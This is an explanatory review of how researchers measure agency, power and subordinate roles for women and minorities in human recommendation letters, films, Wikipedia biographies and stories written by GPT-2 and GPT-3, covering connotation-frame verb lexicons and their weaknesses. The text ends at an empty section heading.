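# Agency and subordinate roles of women and minorities in stories, biographies and recommendation letters written by language models

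## What agency means, and what human-written letters showed

Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and produce new text. People use them to draft recommendation letters, biographies and children's stories, and since about 2019 researchers have studied how such texts portray people of different genders, races and sexual orientations. Part of that research concerns agency, the degree to which a text shows a person acting, deciding and achieving. Its usual counterpart is communion, the degree to which a text portrays a person as warm, helpful and attached to others.

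The two letters below are invented. They concern the same piece of hospital work.

> Peter led our trial of the new triage form. He saw that the old one delayed urgent cases, persuaded the ward managers to drop it and cut the average wait by a fifth. I recommend him without reservation.

> Clara was a treasured member of the team that tried out our new triage form. She supported her colleagues through the change, took guidance gladly and kept spirits high while the average wait fell by a fifth. I recommend her without reservation.

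Neither letter criticizes its subject, and a program that scores text for positive feeling would probably rate them about the same. But the letters describe Peter as causing a change and Clara only as being present for it. The claim under study is that language models write Clara's kind of letter more often for women than for men, that they also give less agency to racial and sexual minorities, and that in stories they tend to cast women and these minorities as helpers, learners, patients or victims.

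### Where the terms come from

The psychologist Alice Eagly and colleagues developed social role theory, which traces beliefs about men and women to the division of labour. People see men mostly in some roles and women mostly in others, and infer that each sex has the traits its usual roles require. Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009), in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, took their definitions of agency and communion from this theory. Agency covers assertiveness, independence and self-confidence, and at work it means speaking assertively, influencing others and starting tasks. Communion covers kindness, sympathy and sensitivity, and at work it means helping, maintaining relationships and accepting other people's direction.

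The definition of communal language includes both kindness and deference, but a letter can praise a surgeon's kindness without presenting her as anyone's subordinate. A count of communal words can therefore mix the two.

The stereotypes are also prescriptive, in that people expect women to be warm and may mark down a woman who seems forceful. Even a well-meaning referee therefore has a reason to leave the forcefulness out. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2023) note in *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* that racial inequality can produce similar perceptions, because it also involves a difference in power. They also print excerpts from two real letters about the same woman, an applicant to a master's programme. A male referee called her "diligent, well behaved and courteous". A female referee called her "very bold" and said she voices her opinion without fear. Since both letters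 are about the same person, agency here has to refer to how a letter describes her rather than to her own character.

### Three things that studies call agency

Some studies examine verbs. "Clara decided" presents Clara as the one who acts, while "Clara waited" does not, however else the text describes her. In 2016, researchers began building word lists that record what verbs imply about the people involved, and in 2017 they added lists that score agency. Other studies examine praise, counting how often a text describes someone as confident or independent and how often as kind or caring. Studies of fiction often examine the plot instead, including who is the doctor and who is the patient, or who rescues whom.

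A text can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A story may describe a girl with agentic adjectives such as "brave" and "brilliant" but keep her in the role of pupil to an elderly inventor throughout. A patient who argues, refuses and insists has agentic verbs but a subordinate role. A head teacher may run the whole school but be praised only for her kindness. A study that finds no gap in adjectives therefore does not rule out a gap in verbs or roles, and much of the apparent disagreement in this field may come from comparing studies that measure different things.

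### The two studies that set expectations

The hypotheses in research on language models came from research on recommendation letters written by people. *Exploring the color of glass* (Trix and Psenka, 2003) examined 312 letters for people hired by a large American medical school between 1992 and 1995. Of these, 222 were for men, 89 were for women and one was for a couple. Men wrote 85 percent of the letters.

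The clearest differences were in omissions and half-hearted support. Trix and Psenka classed 15 percent of the letters for women and 6 percent of those for men as "letters of minimal assurance", which omit something as basic as the applicant's record. They found at least one "doubt raiser" in 24 percent of letters for women and 12 percent of those for men. Doubt raisers include criticism, hedges, faint praise and irrelevant remarks. Both differences were statistically significant. "Grindstone" words such as "hardworking" and "conscientious" appeared in 34 percent of letters for women and 23 percent of those for men.

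About half the letters for each sex mentioned research, but of those, 62 percent of the letters for men mentioned it again, compared with 35 percent of the letters for women. The most common kinds of possessive phrases were "her training", "her teaching" and "her application" for women, and "his research", "his skills and abilities" and "his career" for men.

Trix and Psenka also examined the letters' grammar, and their remarks touch on all three senses of agency. In one letter, the only person "doing pediatric nephrology" is the referee, with the applicant as a colleague in the background. Another dwells on a woman's illness so much that, they observe, she becomes a patient rather than a candidate for associate professor. These are close readings of single letters. The study did not adjust for publications or experience, so some of the difference may reflect what the applicants had done.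 Since every applicant got the job, the letters also cannot show whether wording affects hiring.

Madera and colleagues tried to fix both faults. They collected 624 letters for 194 applicants to eight junior posts in one American psychology department from 1998 to 2006, and used a program to measure what percentage of each letter's words appeared in given lists. The agentic list included "assertive", "ambitious" and "independent", and the communal list included "helpful", "kind" and "tactful". They controlled for the number of publications, honours, courses taught and years of training, and accounted for several letters being about the same person.

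In the study, letters for women contained more communal adjectives (β = 0.16 in size) and more words about other people, such as "family" and "colleagues" (0.12). Letters for men contained more agentic adjectives (0.16). The letters did not differ significantly on a broader index of words about thinking, motion and achievement (0.04). These effects are standardised coefficients (β). A β of 0.16 means that when the predictor rises by one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the outcome rises by 0.16 of a standard deviation, other things equal.

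These are small effects on rare words. Agentic adjectives made up 0.81 percent of the average letter and communal ones 0.69 percent, or about four and three words in a letter of 500. The word lists were also a crude measure. The program counts "conscientious" as a description of the applicant even when the letter applies the word to a research assistant. Three people who did not know the hypotheses rated how agentic each description was, and their ratings correlated with the count of agentic adjectives at only 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The count therefore captured very little of what readers perceive as agency. Later studies of language models rely heavily on similar lists.

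### Whether the wording costs anything

In a second study, Madera and colleagues removed names from the letters, replaced every "he" or "she" with "he/she", and gave the letters to six psychology professors. The professors rated how willing they would be to hire each applicant, on a nine-point scale. Applicants described in more communal terms received lower ratings (β = −0.28), a drop of roughly a third of a point for each standard deviation. Neither agentic wording (β = 0.09) nor the applicant's gender (β = 0.04), which the raters could not see, made a significant difference.

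Madera and colleagues conclude that gender affected ratings indirectly, because letters for women were more communal and such letters received lower ratings. Multiplying the two links (0.28 and 0.26 in their combined model) gives an indirect effect of about 0.07, which is statistically detectable but small.

This study supports a penalty for communal wording, but not a matching reward for agentic wording. Even the penalty is a correlation, since a referee with little to say about someone's research may write about how pleasant they are instead. People who cite the study often overstate it. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), which examined the same question in letters by chat models, cites it as showing that gendered language gives men a higher residency match rate. But the applicants were psychologists seeking faculty posts, the outcome was a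 rating by six people, and women did not score significantly lower overall.

Economics offers better evidence on whether wording affects decisions. In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 9,000 letters written for new economists from 2017 to 2021. Women were about 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to get a letter that stressed ability, and 2 to 3 points more likely to get one that stressed hard work. (This differs somewhat from the distinction between agency and communion, since working hard is also a form of agency, but readers tend to take it as a lesser compliment than talent.) The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,020 academic economists, who saw a candidate called either Julia or Thomas with an otherwise identical record. Those playing recruiters chose which of three letters would make them most likely to offer an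 interview. For Julia, 61 percent chose the ability letter and 21 percent the hard-work letter; for Thomas, the figures were 56 and 26 percent. Only the text and the name varied, so the wording did affect decisions, and an ability letter helped a woman at least as much as a man.

The economists acting as referees showed no significant overall gap between the letters they chose for Julia and for Thomas. But referees who did not know the research on gender in their profession were 14 points less likely to give the ability letter to a woman than to a man, while those who did know it were 13 points more likely. Research on language models uses the same method with matched prompts, which are identical except for the name, pronoun or group. There too, an average near zero can hide differences in both directions.

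### Later letters: a mixed record

Not every study found this pattern. *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation* (Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki, 2007) compared 886 letters for chemists and biochemists and found more similarities than differences between the sexes, although men received more "standout" adjectives such as "superb". *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2022) examined a larger sample of 2,206 letters from 2011 to 2017, chosen to compare particle physics, which has few women, with social sciences, which have many. The letters did not depict men as more agentic or women as more communal in either area. Male physicists used more grindstone words for women, but "brilliant" appeared nearly three times as often in physics letters for women as in those for men.

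Bernstein and colleagues also found a possible explanation for some earlier results. In the social sciences, female referees used more communal words than male referees did, and used them equally for candidates of both sexes. Female candidates in these fields also got a larger share of their letters from women, since men wrote 49 percent of their letters and 68 percent of those for male candidates. Researchers who ignore who wrote the letters could therefore mistake a difference between male and female referees for bias about the applicant. This does not explain the 2009 result, because Madera and colleagues included the referee's gender in their analysis and the gap remained.

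Studies in medicine, where much of this research takes place, disagree. The *Systematic review of specialist selection methods with implications for diversity* lists a study in paediatric surgery that found more communal phrases in letters for women, and one in transplant surgery that found more agentic terms in letters for men. In orthopaedic surgery, a field with very few women, Burkhart, Lavu and colleagues (2025), in *How Prominent Are Gender Bias, Racial Bias, and Score Inflation*, reviewed eight studies covering 18,987 letters and found no evidence of bias against women. Most of the studies that examined word choice found stronger wording for women. Many of the letters were standardised forms with set questions, which may partly explain the result. *Race and gender based differences in descriptions of applicants*, which analysed applications to one orthopaedic programme in 2018, found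 differences in traditional letters that were absent from the standardised ones. But Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026), in *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, looked at 431 free-form letters from 2021–22 for neurology applicants and found no significant difference by gender or race in their main analysis.

The evidence on race is thinner. Zhao and colleagues describe a study of 735 radiology applicants in which letters portrayed White and Asian applicants as more agentic than other groups, and women as more agentic than men. They also cite a general surgery study in which Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to receive communal than agentic terms. The orthopaedic review found no consistent racial difference, and the neurology sample had only 72 letters for under-represented minorities, too few to rule out a modest difference. None of these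 studies compared applicants by sexual orientation.

The strongest results come from letters of the 1990s and early 2000s, but the economics letters, which run to 2021, still show a gap. The differences between results therefore probably depend on field and format as much as on date. A language model that wrote identically about men and women would not clearly depart from current human practice.

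### Harm without a hiring decision

Job ratings concern what researchers call allocational harm, in which a system leads to someone losing an opportunity or resource. A system does representational harm when it depicts a group as lesser, reduces it to a stereotype or leaves it out, whether or not anyone loses a job as a result. Wan and colleagues trace the two terms to work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others from 2017 onwards. A recommendation letter can do both kinds of harm. A bedtime story in which the daughter assists and the son decides doesn't allocate anything, so any objection to it has to be about representation. That objection is harder to test, because no single story about a helpful girl demeans anyone. Any harm would come from a pattern across many stories.

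### How a model could acquire the pattern, or lose it

A language model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in existing text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers after each attempt to make the actual word more likely. If "she" precedes "supported" more often than "he" does in that text, the model's predictions come to reflect the difference. In alignment training, which follows, developers supply examples of good answers, have people or other models compare alternative answers, and adjust the numbers to make the preferred answers more likely. The result is an aligned chat model, which follows instructions and avoids harmful output.

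Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, suggest that pretraining text carries human bias and that later optimisation may have reduced it. This is plausible, but both parts need qualification. Real recommendation letters are confidential, and Zhao and colleagues report that no public collection exists. A model has probably learned the genre from templates and advice pages, and its ideas about men and women from fiction, biography and news, so studies of human letters suggest what to look for without identifying the source. Alignment can reinforce the bias as well as counter it. Raters who find a warm letter about a woman natural will reward it, while raters alert to stereotypes will mark it down and may push the model past parity. A rater who compares two charming bedtime stories, both with a girl who helps, has no reason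 to object to either, because the pattern is visible only across hundreds of stories.

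## Measuring agency from verbs: connotation frames, from 2016

To find a pattern across hundreds of stories, researchers needed a measure that a program could apply, and verbs offered one. If a man implores a tribunal to show mercy, the verb implies that the tribunal has authority over him, while "demands" would imply the reverse. He wants the same thing in both cases, and no adjective describes him in either. Researchers used the first lexicons (labeled word lists) of such implications to study news and films, years before anyone applied them to chat models.

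### What a connotation frame records

*Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015), published in conference proceedings in 2016, proposed a format for recording what a verb implies about its subject and its object. The main example is "violate". Writing that x violated y implies that x is to blame and y deserves sympathy, that y dislikes x, that something bad happened to y, that y had some worth, and that y is unhappy. Each verb has nine entries, each marked positive, negative or neutral. Three cover the writer's attitude to the subject, the writer's attitude to the object, and the subject's attitude to the object. The other six cover the effect on the subject and the object, their worth, and their states of mind.

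The researchers listed 2,400 verbs that appear more than 200 times in an archive of the *New York Times* and paid online workers to annotate the 1,000 most frequent. In a pilot, workers struggled to judge verbs shown without context, so the researchers put each verb into five short generic sentences, and three workers judged each sentence. The researchers averaged each verb's 15 judgements on a scale from −1 to 1 and treated averages between −0.25 and 0.25 as neutral.

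The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.25. But on the questions about attitudes, effects and states of mind, at most about 8 percent of pairs of answers consisted of one positive and one negative.

### Adding power and agency

*Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) added power and agency to the 2016 frames. Power concerns which of two participants has authority over the other. Someone who dominates a person has power over them, while someone who honours a person implies that the person honoured is more important. Agency concerns only the subject, and whether the action makes them seem powerful, decisive and able to push their own story forward. People who "determine" things have high agency, and people who "experience" things have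 low agency.

Three online workers judged each of about 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency. This time the workers saw only placeholders, as in "X rescues Y", so that gendered names or pronouns could not influence their judgments. For power, they chose whether X or Y had more authority, or whether the two were about equal. For agency, they chose high, moderate or low.

About 78 percent of verbs got the high-agency label and only 11 percent the low one, while 73 percent gave power to the subject. Pairs of workers chose the same label 56 percent of the time for power (alpha 0.34) and 51 percent for agency (alpha 0.27). Sap and colleagues report that agreement rises to 96 percent for power and 94 percent for agency if a middle label counts as agreeing with either extreme. That test is lenient, since two people picking among three labels at random would pass it 78 percent of the time.

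Power and agency also overlap, which is unsurprising because the definition of agency includes the word "powerful". In the film scripts that Sap and colleagues later studied, characters with more high-agency verbs tended to have more verbs that gave them power over someone else. The correlation was 0.41 after allowing for the number of words, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable.

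### Men and women in 772 film scripts

A program guessed the gender of about 21,000 characters in the scripts from first names and from words such as "duchess". Women made up 34.6 percent of these characters. The program then found the verbs in the scene descriptions that had each character as their subject.

Sap and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds that a character is female change with the character's verbs. They controlled for the number of words, since men get more of the script, and corrected for testing several measures. When high-agency verbs rose by one standard deviation, the odds that the character was female fell by about 61 percent (β = −0.951). With the same increase in verbs that gave the subject power over someone, the odds fell by 37 percent (β = −0.468), and with low-agency verbs they rose by 32 percent (β = 0.277). Verbs that placed the subject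 under someone else's authority showed no significant difference between women and men. These β values are changes in log-odds, so they can't be compared with the coefficients for recommendation letters. The findings held when the researchers controlled for genre and for individual films.

The coefficient for high-agency verbs was even larger in dialogue (−2.177), but there the program counted the verbs characters spoke, regardless of who performed the action. Female characters also hedged more, and male characters gave more orders.

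Sap and colleagues compared their scores with the Bechdel test, which a film passes if two named women talk to each other about something other than a man. Films in which women used more high-agency verbs in dialogue were less likely to pass. The researchers suggest that such films may show women mainly among men. *Cinderella* passes the test, but its heroine has much less power and agency in the plot summary than Elsa has in the summary of *Frozen*.

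Sap and colleagues present the film study partly as a check on the lexicon, because it detected a known bias. This is weak support by itself, since a lexicon that exaggerated the difference between men's and women's verbs would also have passed.

### A story scored by hand

To turn verb labels into scores for people, a program works through these steps:

1. Parse each sentence to find its verbs and their subjects and objects.
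2. Work out which character each name and pronoun refers to.
3. Reduce each verb to its dictionary form and look up its labels.
4. Give the subject +1 for a high-agency verb, −1 for a low-agency verb and 0 for a moderate one. For power, give +1 to whichever participant has more and −1 to the other.
5. Divide each character's total by the number of times that character appeared with a scored verb.

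An object receives a power score but no agency score, because the agency label describes only the subject. The following story is invented, but published examples confirm the labels of its verbs.

| Sentence | Mina | The duke |
|---|---|---|
| Mina searched for the duke. | agency +1 | |
| The duke waited in the garden. | | agency −1 |
| She amused him. | agency +1, power −1 | power +1 |
| He beckoned her forward. | power −1 | agency +1, power +1 |
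| **Average** | **agency +1, power −1** | **agency 0, power +1** |

The duke gets no power score from the opening sentence because he is the object of "for", not of the verb. The third sentence adapts "She amuses him", an example that *Contextual Affective Analysis* (Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov, 2019) uses to show how agency and power can differ. The woman acts, but the verb implies that the man is the person worth pleasing. Over the whole story, Mina has more agency than the duke but less power. Someone would have to measure both to find that she is a strong heroine in a subordinate role.

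The duke's agency score of 0 is also low for this lexicon. Most of its verbs are labeled high-agency, so a character who performed each one once would average about +0.7. For power, the same calculation gives the subject about +0.6 and the object about −0.6, so a power score partly reflects how often a character is the subject of a sentence. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing characters or groups.

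### Scoring verbs in context

The lexicon gives a verb one label for all its uses, but a hero who deserves a title is portrayed more favourably than a boy who deserves punishment. Field and colleagues reanalysed the raw judgements behind the 2016 frames to see how much such differences matter. For the writer's attitude to the subject, agreement between annotators (alpha) rose from 0.28 when they pooled all five sentences for a verb to 0.40 when they treated each sentence separately. Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators was therefore a difference between sentences. They could not repeat the check for power and agency, because Sap and colleagues had collected those labels without context.

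The researchers addressed this by training a classifier. A language model called ELMo turned each occurrence of a verb into a list of 1,024 numbers that depended on the surrounding words. For each verb in the lexicon, the researchers averaged these lists over all its occurrences and trained the classifier to predict the verb's label from the average. They then applied the classifier to single occurrences, so that "pushed him away" could get a different score from "push society". The classifier could also score verbs missing from the lexicon, which made up more than 70 percent of the verbs in their collection.

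The collection consisted of 27,602 online articles from 2017 and 2018 that mentioned the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment. To test the scores, two people read 30 of the articles and ranked the people and organisations in them by power. The contextual scores correctly identified the more powerful of two names in 71.4 percent of 49 comparisons. The plain lexicon was right in 57.1 percent, and choosing the name with more mentions was right in 59.1 percent. The last two methods differ by a single comparison, but the result gives no sign that the lexicon did better than counting mentions. The individual readers agreed with their own averaged ranking in at most 83.7 percent of comparisons, so the scores could not be expected to come close to 100 percent.

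In these articles, the people with the lowest power scores were mostly women, several of them accusers. Agency was more evenly spread, and Hillary Clinton and the actor Frances McDormand scored near the top. A woman known as Grace, who had accused the comedian Aziz Ansari, scored low partly because of sentences like one saying she "felt pressured" into sex, but that may simply be what she said happened. A verb score can't show whether a news report is slanted or fairly describes someone who had little control. Low scores are harder to defend in invented stories, because the writer also decides what happens.

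### Biographies of LGBT people in three languages

Park, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, compared accounts of the same lives to separate differences in wording from differences in fact. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing over a homosexual relationship, and he underwent hormone injections. English Wikipedia used the verb "accepted" for his decision to have the injections, while the Spanish edition used a verb meaning "chose" and the Russian edition used one meaning "preferred". Only the English verb suggests that he had little control.

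The researchers collected new labels in English, Russian and Spanish, with 300 verbs per language, three real news contexts per verb and three annotators per context. They used these labels to measure how often the methods behind earlier lexicons gave wrong results. Using one label per verb regardless of context gave the wrong agency label 31 percent of the time in English. Using labels for translated English verbs instead of Russian or Spanish ones gave the wrong label about half the time. The translators found no single word for "agency" in Russian, Chinese or French and had to describe it.

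Park and colleagues then scored Wikipedia biographies of 1,340 LGBT people. They matched each person with someone not listed as LGBT who had similar Wikipedia categories, such as nationality and profession. In English, the LGBT biographies scored significantly higher than the matched biographies on agency, power and favourable attitude. In Russian, they scored significantly lower on all three. In Spanish, they also scored lower on all three, but only the difference in agency was significant. The same people appear in all three editions, so their actual lives cannot explain the differences between languages.

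Some of the difference in agency comes from which events each article covers. The Russian article on the activist Cleve Jones emphasized his shock as friends died of AIDS and an attack by two men who tried to kill him. The English article left these out and described the projects he started. A reader might well find the Russian article more sympathetic, even though its verbs portray him as having less agency.

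The study also shows that the task is hard to automate. The best classifiers scored between 46 and 52 out of 100 for agency on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Park and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the classifiers' output alone and recommend using it to find articles that a person should read.

### Riveter, and who wins wars

Maria Antoniak and colleagues packaged the procedure as a free tool in *Riveter* (2023). It parses the text, resolves pronouns, looks up verbs in the published lexicons and gives an average score for each character or group. The paper applies the tool to stories by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Riveter uses fixed labels for verbs, so it is easier to run and check than the contextual classifiers, but it has the faults of a fixed list.

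In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) used Riveter on 16,058 Wikipedia articles about 2,542 battles in 20 languages. For each battle, they compared the power and agency scores of the side that spoke the article's language with those of its enemy. The side that spoke the article's language scored higher in Japanese, Hebrew and Russian articles, while the enemy scored higher in Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles.

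Battle outcomes may explain most of the differences between the 20 languages. The gap in agency between own side and enemy rose almost in step with the share of battles won, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Winning armies "capture" and "advance" more often than losing ones. Some differences remained after the researchers controlled for victory and defeat, including a larger gap in Japanese than in English, but the raw scores largely reflected who won rather than national bias. Studies of films or model-written stories face a similar difficulty if men are more often soldiers in them, although who is cast as a soldier is part of what those researchers want to know.

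Xia and Gomez-Zara translated every article into English before scoring it, and Park and colleagues' results give reason to distrust that step. However, Xia and Gomez-Zara asked native speakers of four languages to check 50 examples each, and agreement on power and agency did not differ significantly between the languages. This makes a large distortion from translation less likely, but 50 examples are too few to reveal a small one.

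### Denial of agency and dehumanisation

Some researchers connect low agency with dehumanisation, the treatment of people as less than human. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) examines how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. It measures four components of dehumanisation drawn from social psychology: very negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust and comparison with vermin. Denial of agency means failing to credit members of a group with control over their own actions and decisions.

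They measured it in two ways. First, they found sentences whose subject contained a label such as "gay" or "lesbian", looked up the main verb in Sap and colleagues' lexicon, and calculated the share of subjects with high-agency verbs. Second, they took the 500 words that the newspaper used in contexts most similar to those of each label, and averaged the words' dominance scores from a separate lexicon, in which "powerful" and "leadership" score high and "weak" and "frail" score low. Mendelsohn and colleagues acknowledge that dominance is closer to power over others than to control over oneself.

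Over the 30 years, the words around LGBTQ labels came to convey more dominance, which suggests less denial of agency, but Mendelsohn and colleagues could not reproduce the trend with verbs. This may be due to a lack of data, because a verb counts only if the label is part of its subject, and most sentences about a group do not take that form.

Even a clear fall in agency would not show dehumanisation. "The princess waited for her prince" gives the princess low agency but expresses no contempt or disgust. The psychologists whom Mendelsohn and colleagues cite also define agency to include feeling emotion and pain, alongside acting and thinking, but the verb lexicon gives low agency to someone who "experiences" things, although the verb implies the inner life that dehumanising writers deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only some accounts of dehumanisation are based on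 seeing people as lacking agency or reason. Others are based on the harm done to people, which counting verbs cannot establish.

Dehumanising text can also portray its victims as having high agency. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) studied how 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda described Jews, using a dictionary that separated words for agency ("plan", "think") from words for experience ("hurt", "enjoy"). Between 1927 and the summer of 1941, experience words declined and agency words showed no significant trend. After the mass murder began, agency words became more common. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists had come to portray Jews as scheming enemies who could plan but had no human morality. The evidence is thin, since only 58 of 210 months had enough text and the rise was only just significant (p = 0.04).

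A low score for a group in model-written stories is therefore evidence only about the group's agency. To call the stories dehumanising, a researcher would also need to find some of the other components of dehumanisation.

### Where the method goes wrong

A verb missing from the lexicon doesn't count toward anyone's score. The lexicons draw on newspapers and film scripts, and may cover recommendation letters or bedtime stories less well. Language models can help fill such gaps, though training may be needed. *Probing Power by Prompting* (Khanehzar, Cohn and colleagues, 2023) tested three models from 2018 and 2019 on sentences such as "The crowd hails the leader". The models had to predict whether the leader has more power than the crowd, as with "hails", or less, as with "approves". Without further training, the best F1 score was 60 out of 100, against 48 for random guessing. After training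 on labelled verbs, the best score was 79. The test left out verbs that imply equal power, which made the task easier.

*Negation and irony.* A program that only looks up verbs will score "She did not amuse him" and "She amused him" alike, because they have the same subject, verb and object. The description of Riveter includes no step for negation. Irony is harder to handle. In "Clara graciously led us into bankruptcy", the verb counts as high-agency if "led" has the label one would expect, although the praise is ironic. The studies described here do not show how often either problem causes errors. Negation could matter a good deal in fiction, where characters often refuse, fail and nearly do things.

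In a passive sentence such as "Mina was beckoned by the duke", Mina is the grammatical subject but the duke acts. Field and colleagues therefore treat the subject of a passive verb as its object. Their program scores only subjects and objects, so the duke, who follows "by", gets no score. The description of Riveter mentions no step for passives. Xia and Gomez-Zara trace part of the favourable Russian portrayal to the verb "award", and quote a sentence in which a soldier "was posthumously awarded" a medal. A program that treats the soldier as the subject of an active verb would wrongly credit him with giving the medal.

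The lexicon covers only verbs, so it misses that Mina is "fearless", that the duke is her employer and that Clara, in the invented letter, was "a treasured member of the team". It also has only one label for "take", so Clara's "took guidance gladly" gets the same label as taking command. These gaps are one reason some later researchers turned to classifiers that label whole sentences.

Measuring people's agency requires first finding them in the text, and programs can miss them. Field and colleagues searched ten articles by hand and found 28 people and organisations with at least three mentions, while their program found four. Possessives also cause trouble. The grammatical subject of "her eyes searched the room" is "her eyes", and *Riveter* reports an error with that phrase.

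Park and colleagues discarded the work of 14.4 percent of their annotators for disagreeing too often with the rest, but agreement on agency in English was still low, with an alpha of 0.20. Better instructions might help a little. But people may really differ over whether a woman who amuses a duke is in charge of the situation, and one label per verb hides that difference.

Many of these errors would affect descriptions of men and women about equally. They would make a real gap look smaller, so finding no difference with this method does not show that there is none. Errors that depend on the group are more dangerous because they can create a false gap. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that researchers have found gender bias in the programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. If such a program tends to match "surgeon" with male pronouns, it may assign a female surgeon's decisions to the wrong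 character, and she will score as passive even though the story describes her making them.

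## Stories by GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first chat models, 2019 to 2024

The early studies of how language models portray people examined GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The original versions of GPT-2 and its 2020 successor, GPT-3, continued whatever text a user typed instead of following instructions, so researchers who wanted a story had to supply its beginning. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could write a story on request. Newer models have since replaced all three, so results about them do not describe what chatbots write today.

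### Regard in single sentences

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, gave the smallest version of GPT-2 sentence openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for". They wrote five openings about occupation and five about respect, and filled each with a woman, a man, a Black person, a White person, a gay person or a straight person. They collected 500 completions of each kind for each group.

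Programs that score sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording is, worked poorly on this material. Two of them rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The researchers therefore defined regard, which is how favourably a sentence leads readers to see the person in it. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard. Three annotators labelled 360 completions in which "XYZ" replaced the words identifying the group, and the researchers trained a classifier on some of these labels. It labelled nearly four-fifths of the sentences correctly in a test of only 30.

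Completions about Black people and gay people expressed negative regard more often than those about White and straight people, whether the opening concerned occupation or respect. Completions about women were more negative than those about men after openings about occupation, where "prostitute" appeared frequently, but less negative after openings about respect. An older Google model showed smaller differences between groups.

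Regard does not measure agency, because a sentence can express low regard for someone with authority over others, such as a pimp, or high regard for someone in a subordinate role, such as a devoted assistant. *Towards Understanding Gender-Seniority Compound Bias* (2022) came closer to studying subordinate roles by testing GPT-2 on gender and rank in the US Senate and in American universities. In both settings, the model associated women more with junior positions and men more with senior ones.

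### GPT-3 continues sentences from novels

Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, moved from sentences to whole stories. They took 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary works of fiction in English, including bestsellers and Pulitzer Prize winners. For each character, they picked ten sentences that named the character but contained no "he" or "she". GPT-3 continued each sentence five times, producing about 108,000 stories. For comparison, they took the passage that begins with the same sentence in the original book.

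Because the prompts left out gendered pronouns, GPT-3 could make the same character a man in one story and a woman in another. For example, it called Douloti, a character from Mahasweta Devi's *Imaginary Maps*, "he" in one story and "she" in another. Lucy and Bamman paired such stories at random and repeated their analyses on the 7,334 paired stories. Without the pairing, stories about women might differ from stories about men only because novelists had put women in different situations.

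The researchers first compared the stories' subject matter using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimates each topic's share of a text. They used 50 topics, so the average share is 2 percent. The table shows each topic's average share in stories with a feminine main character minus its average share in stories with a masculine one, in percentage points.

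| Topic | All GPT-3 stories | Paired stories |
|---|---|---|
| Family | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Appearance | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Politics | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| War | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Machines | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Differences between the opening sentences therefore seem to explain more than half of the gap in politics, but little of the gap in appearance. The differences across all topics closely followed those in the novels, with a correlation of 0.84. Stories were also more likely to stay on their opening topic when it fitted the stereotype for the main character's gender, such as politics for men and family for women.

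Next, Lucy and Bamman scored the verbs and adjectives attached to each main character for appearance, intellect and power. They used word embeddings rather than counting listed words. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. A word's appearance score is its average similarity to 201 words about beauty and sex, and its intellect score is its average similarity to 98 words about the mind.

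Similarity works badly for power, because opposites such as "strong" and "weak" occur in similar contexts. The researchers therefore averaged the embeddings of 113 words for strength and dominance, subtracted the average for 141 words for weakness, dependence, submission and fear, and measured how far each word pointed in the resulting direction:

score(x) = cos(x, average of strong words − average of weak words)

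The cosine (cos) of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. "Power" here is a trait of one person and includes not being afraid, whereas in connotation frames it is authority over someone else.

Feminine characters scored higher on appearance and lower on power than masculine ones in the novels, in GPT-3's stories and in the paired subset. Feminine characters usually scored highest on intellect, but there was no significant difference in the paired subset. Characters in the novels scored higher on power and intellect than GPT-3's characters. The gaps between feminine and masculine characters were of similar size in both, so GPT-3 did not clearly exaggerate the gaps in published fiction.

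GPT-3 wrote both the pronoun and the plot in the paired stories, so a story that turned to war in its first line may have made "he" more likely afterwards, rather than "he" making war more likely. The model linked war with men in either case, but only matched prompts, which fix the character's gender in advance, could show how much gender alone changes the story.

Lucy and Bamman also examined whether a forceful opening led to a more powerful character. They selected prompts in which the character was the subject of a verb rated high-power in Sap and colleagues' lexicon. Power scores in the rest of the story barely changed. Non-masculine characters introduced with such a verb still scored lower on average than masculine characters in general. Verbs of thinking, such as "interpret" and "critique", did raise intellect scores.

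This was a mild test of whether a prompt can override the stereotype, though people sometimes cite such results as evidence that it cannot. The test changed a single verb at the start of a story that typically ran to more than a thousand words. The verb implied authority over someone, but the stories were then checked for words about personal strength. Lucy and Bamman suggest that more targeted prompts might work better.

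### Motives and feelings in very short stories

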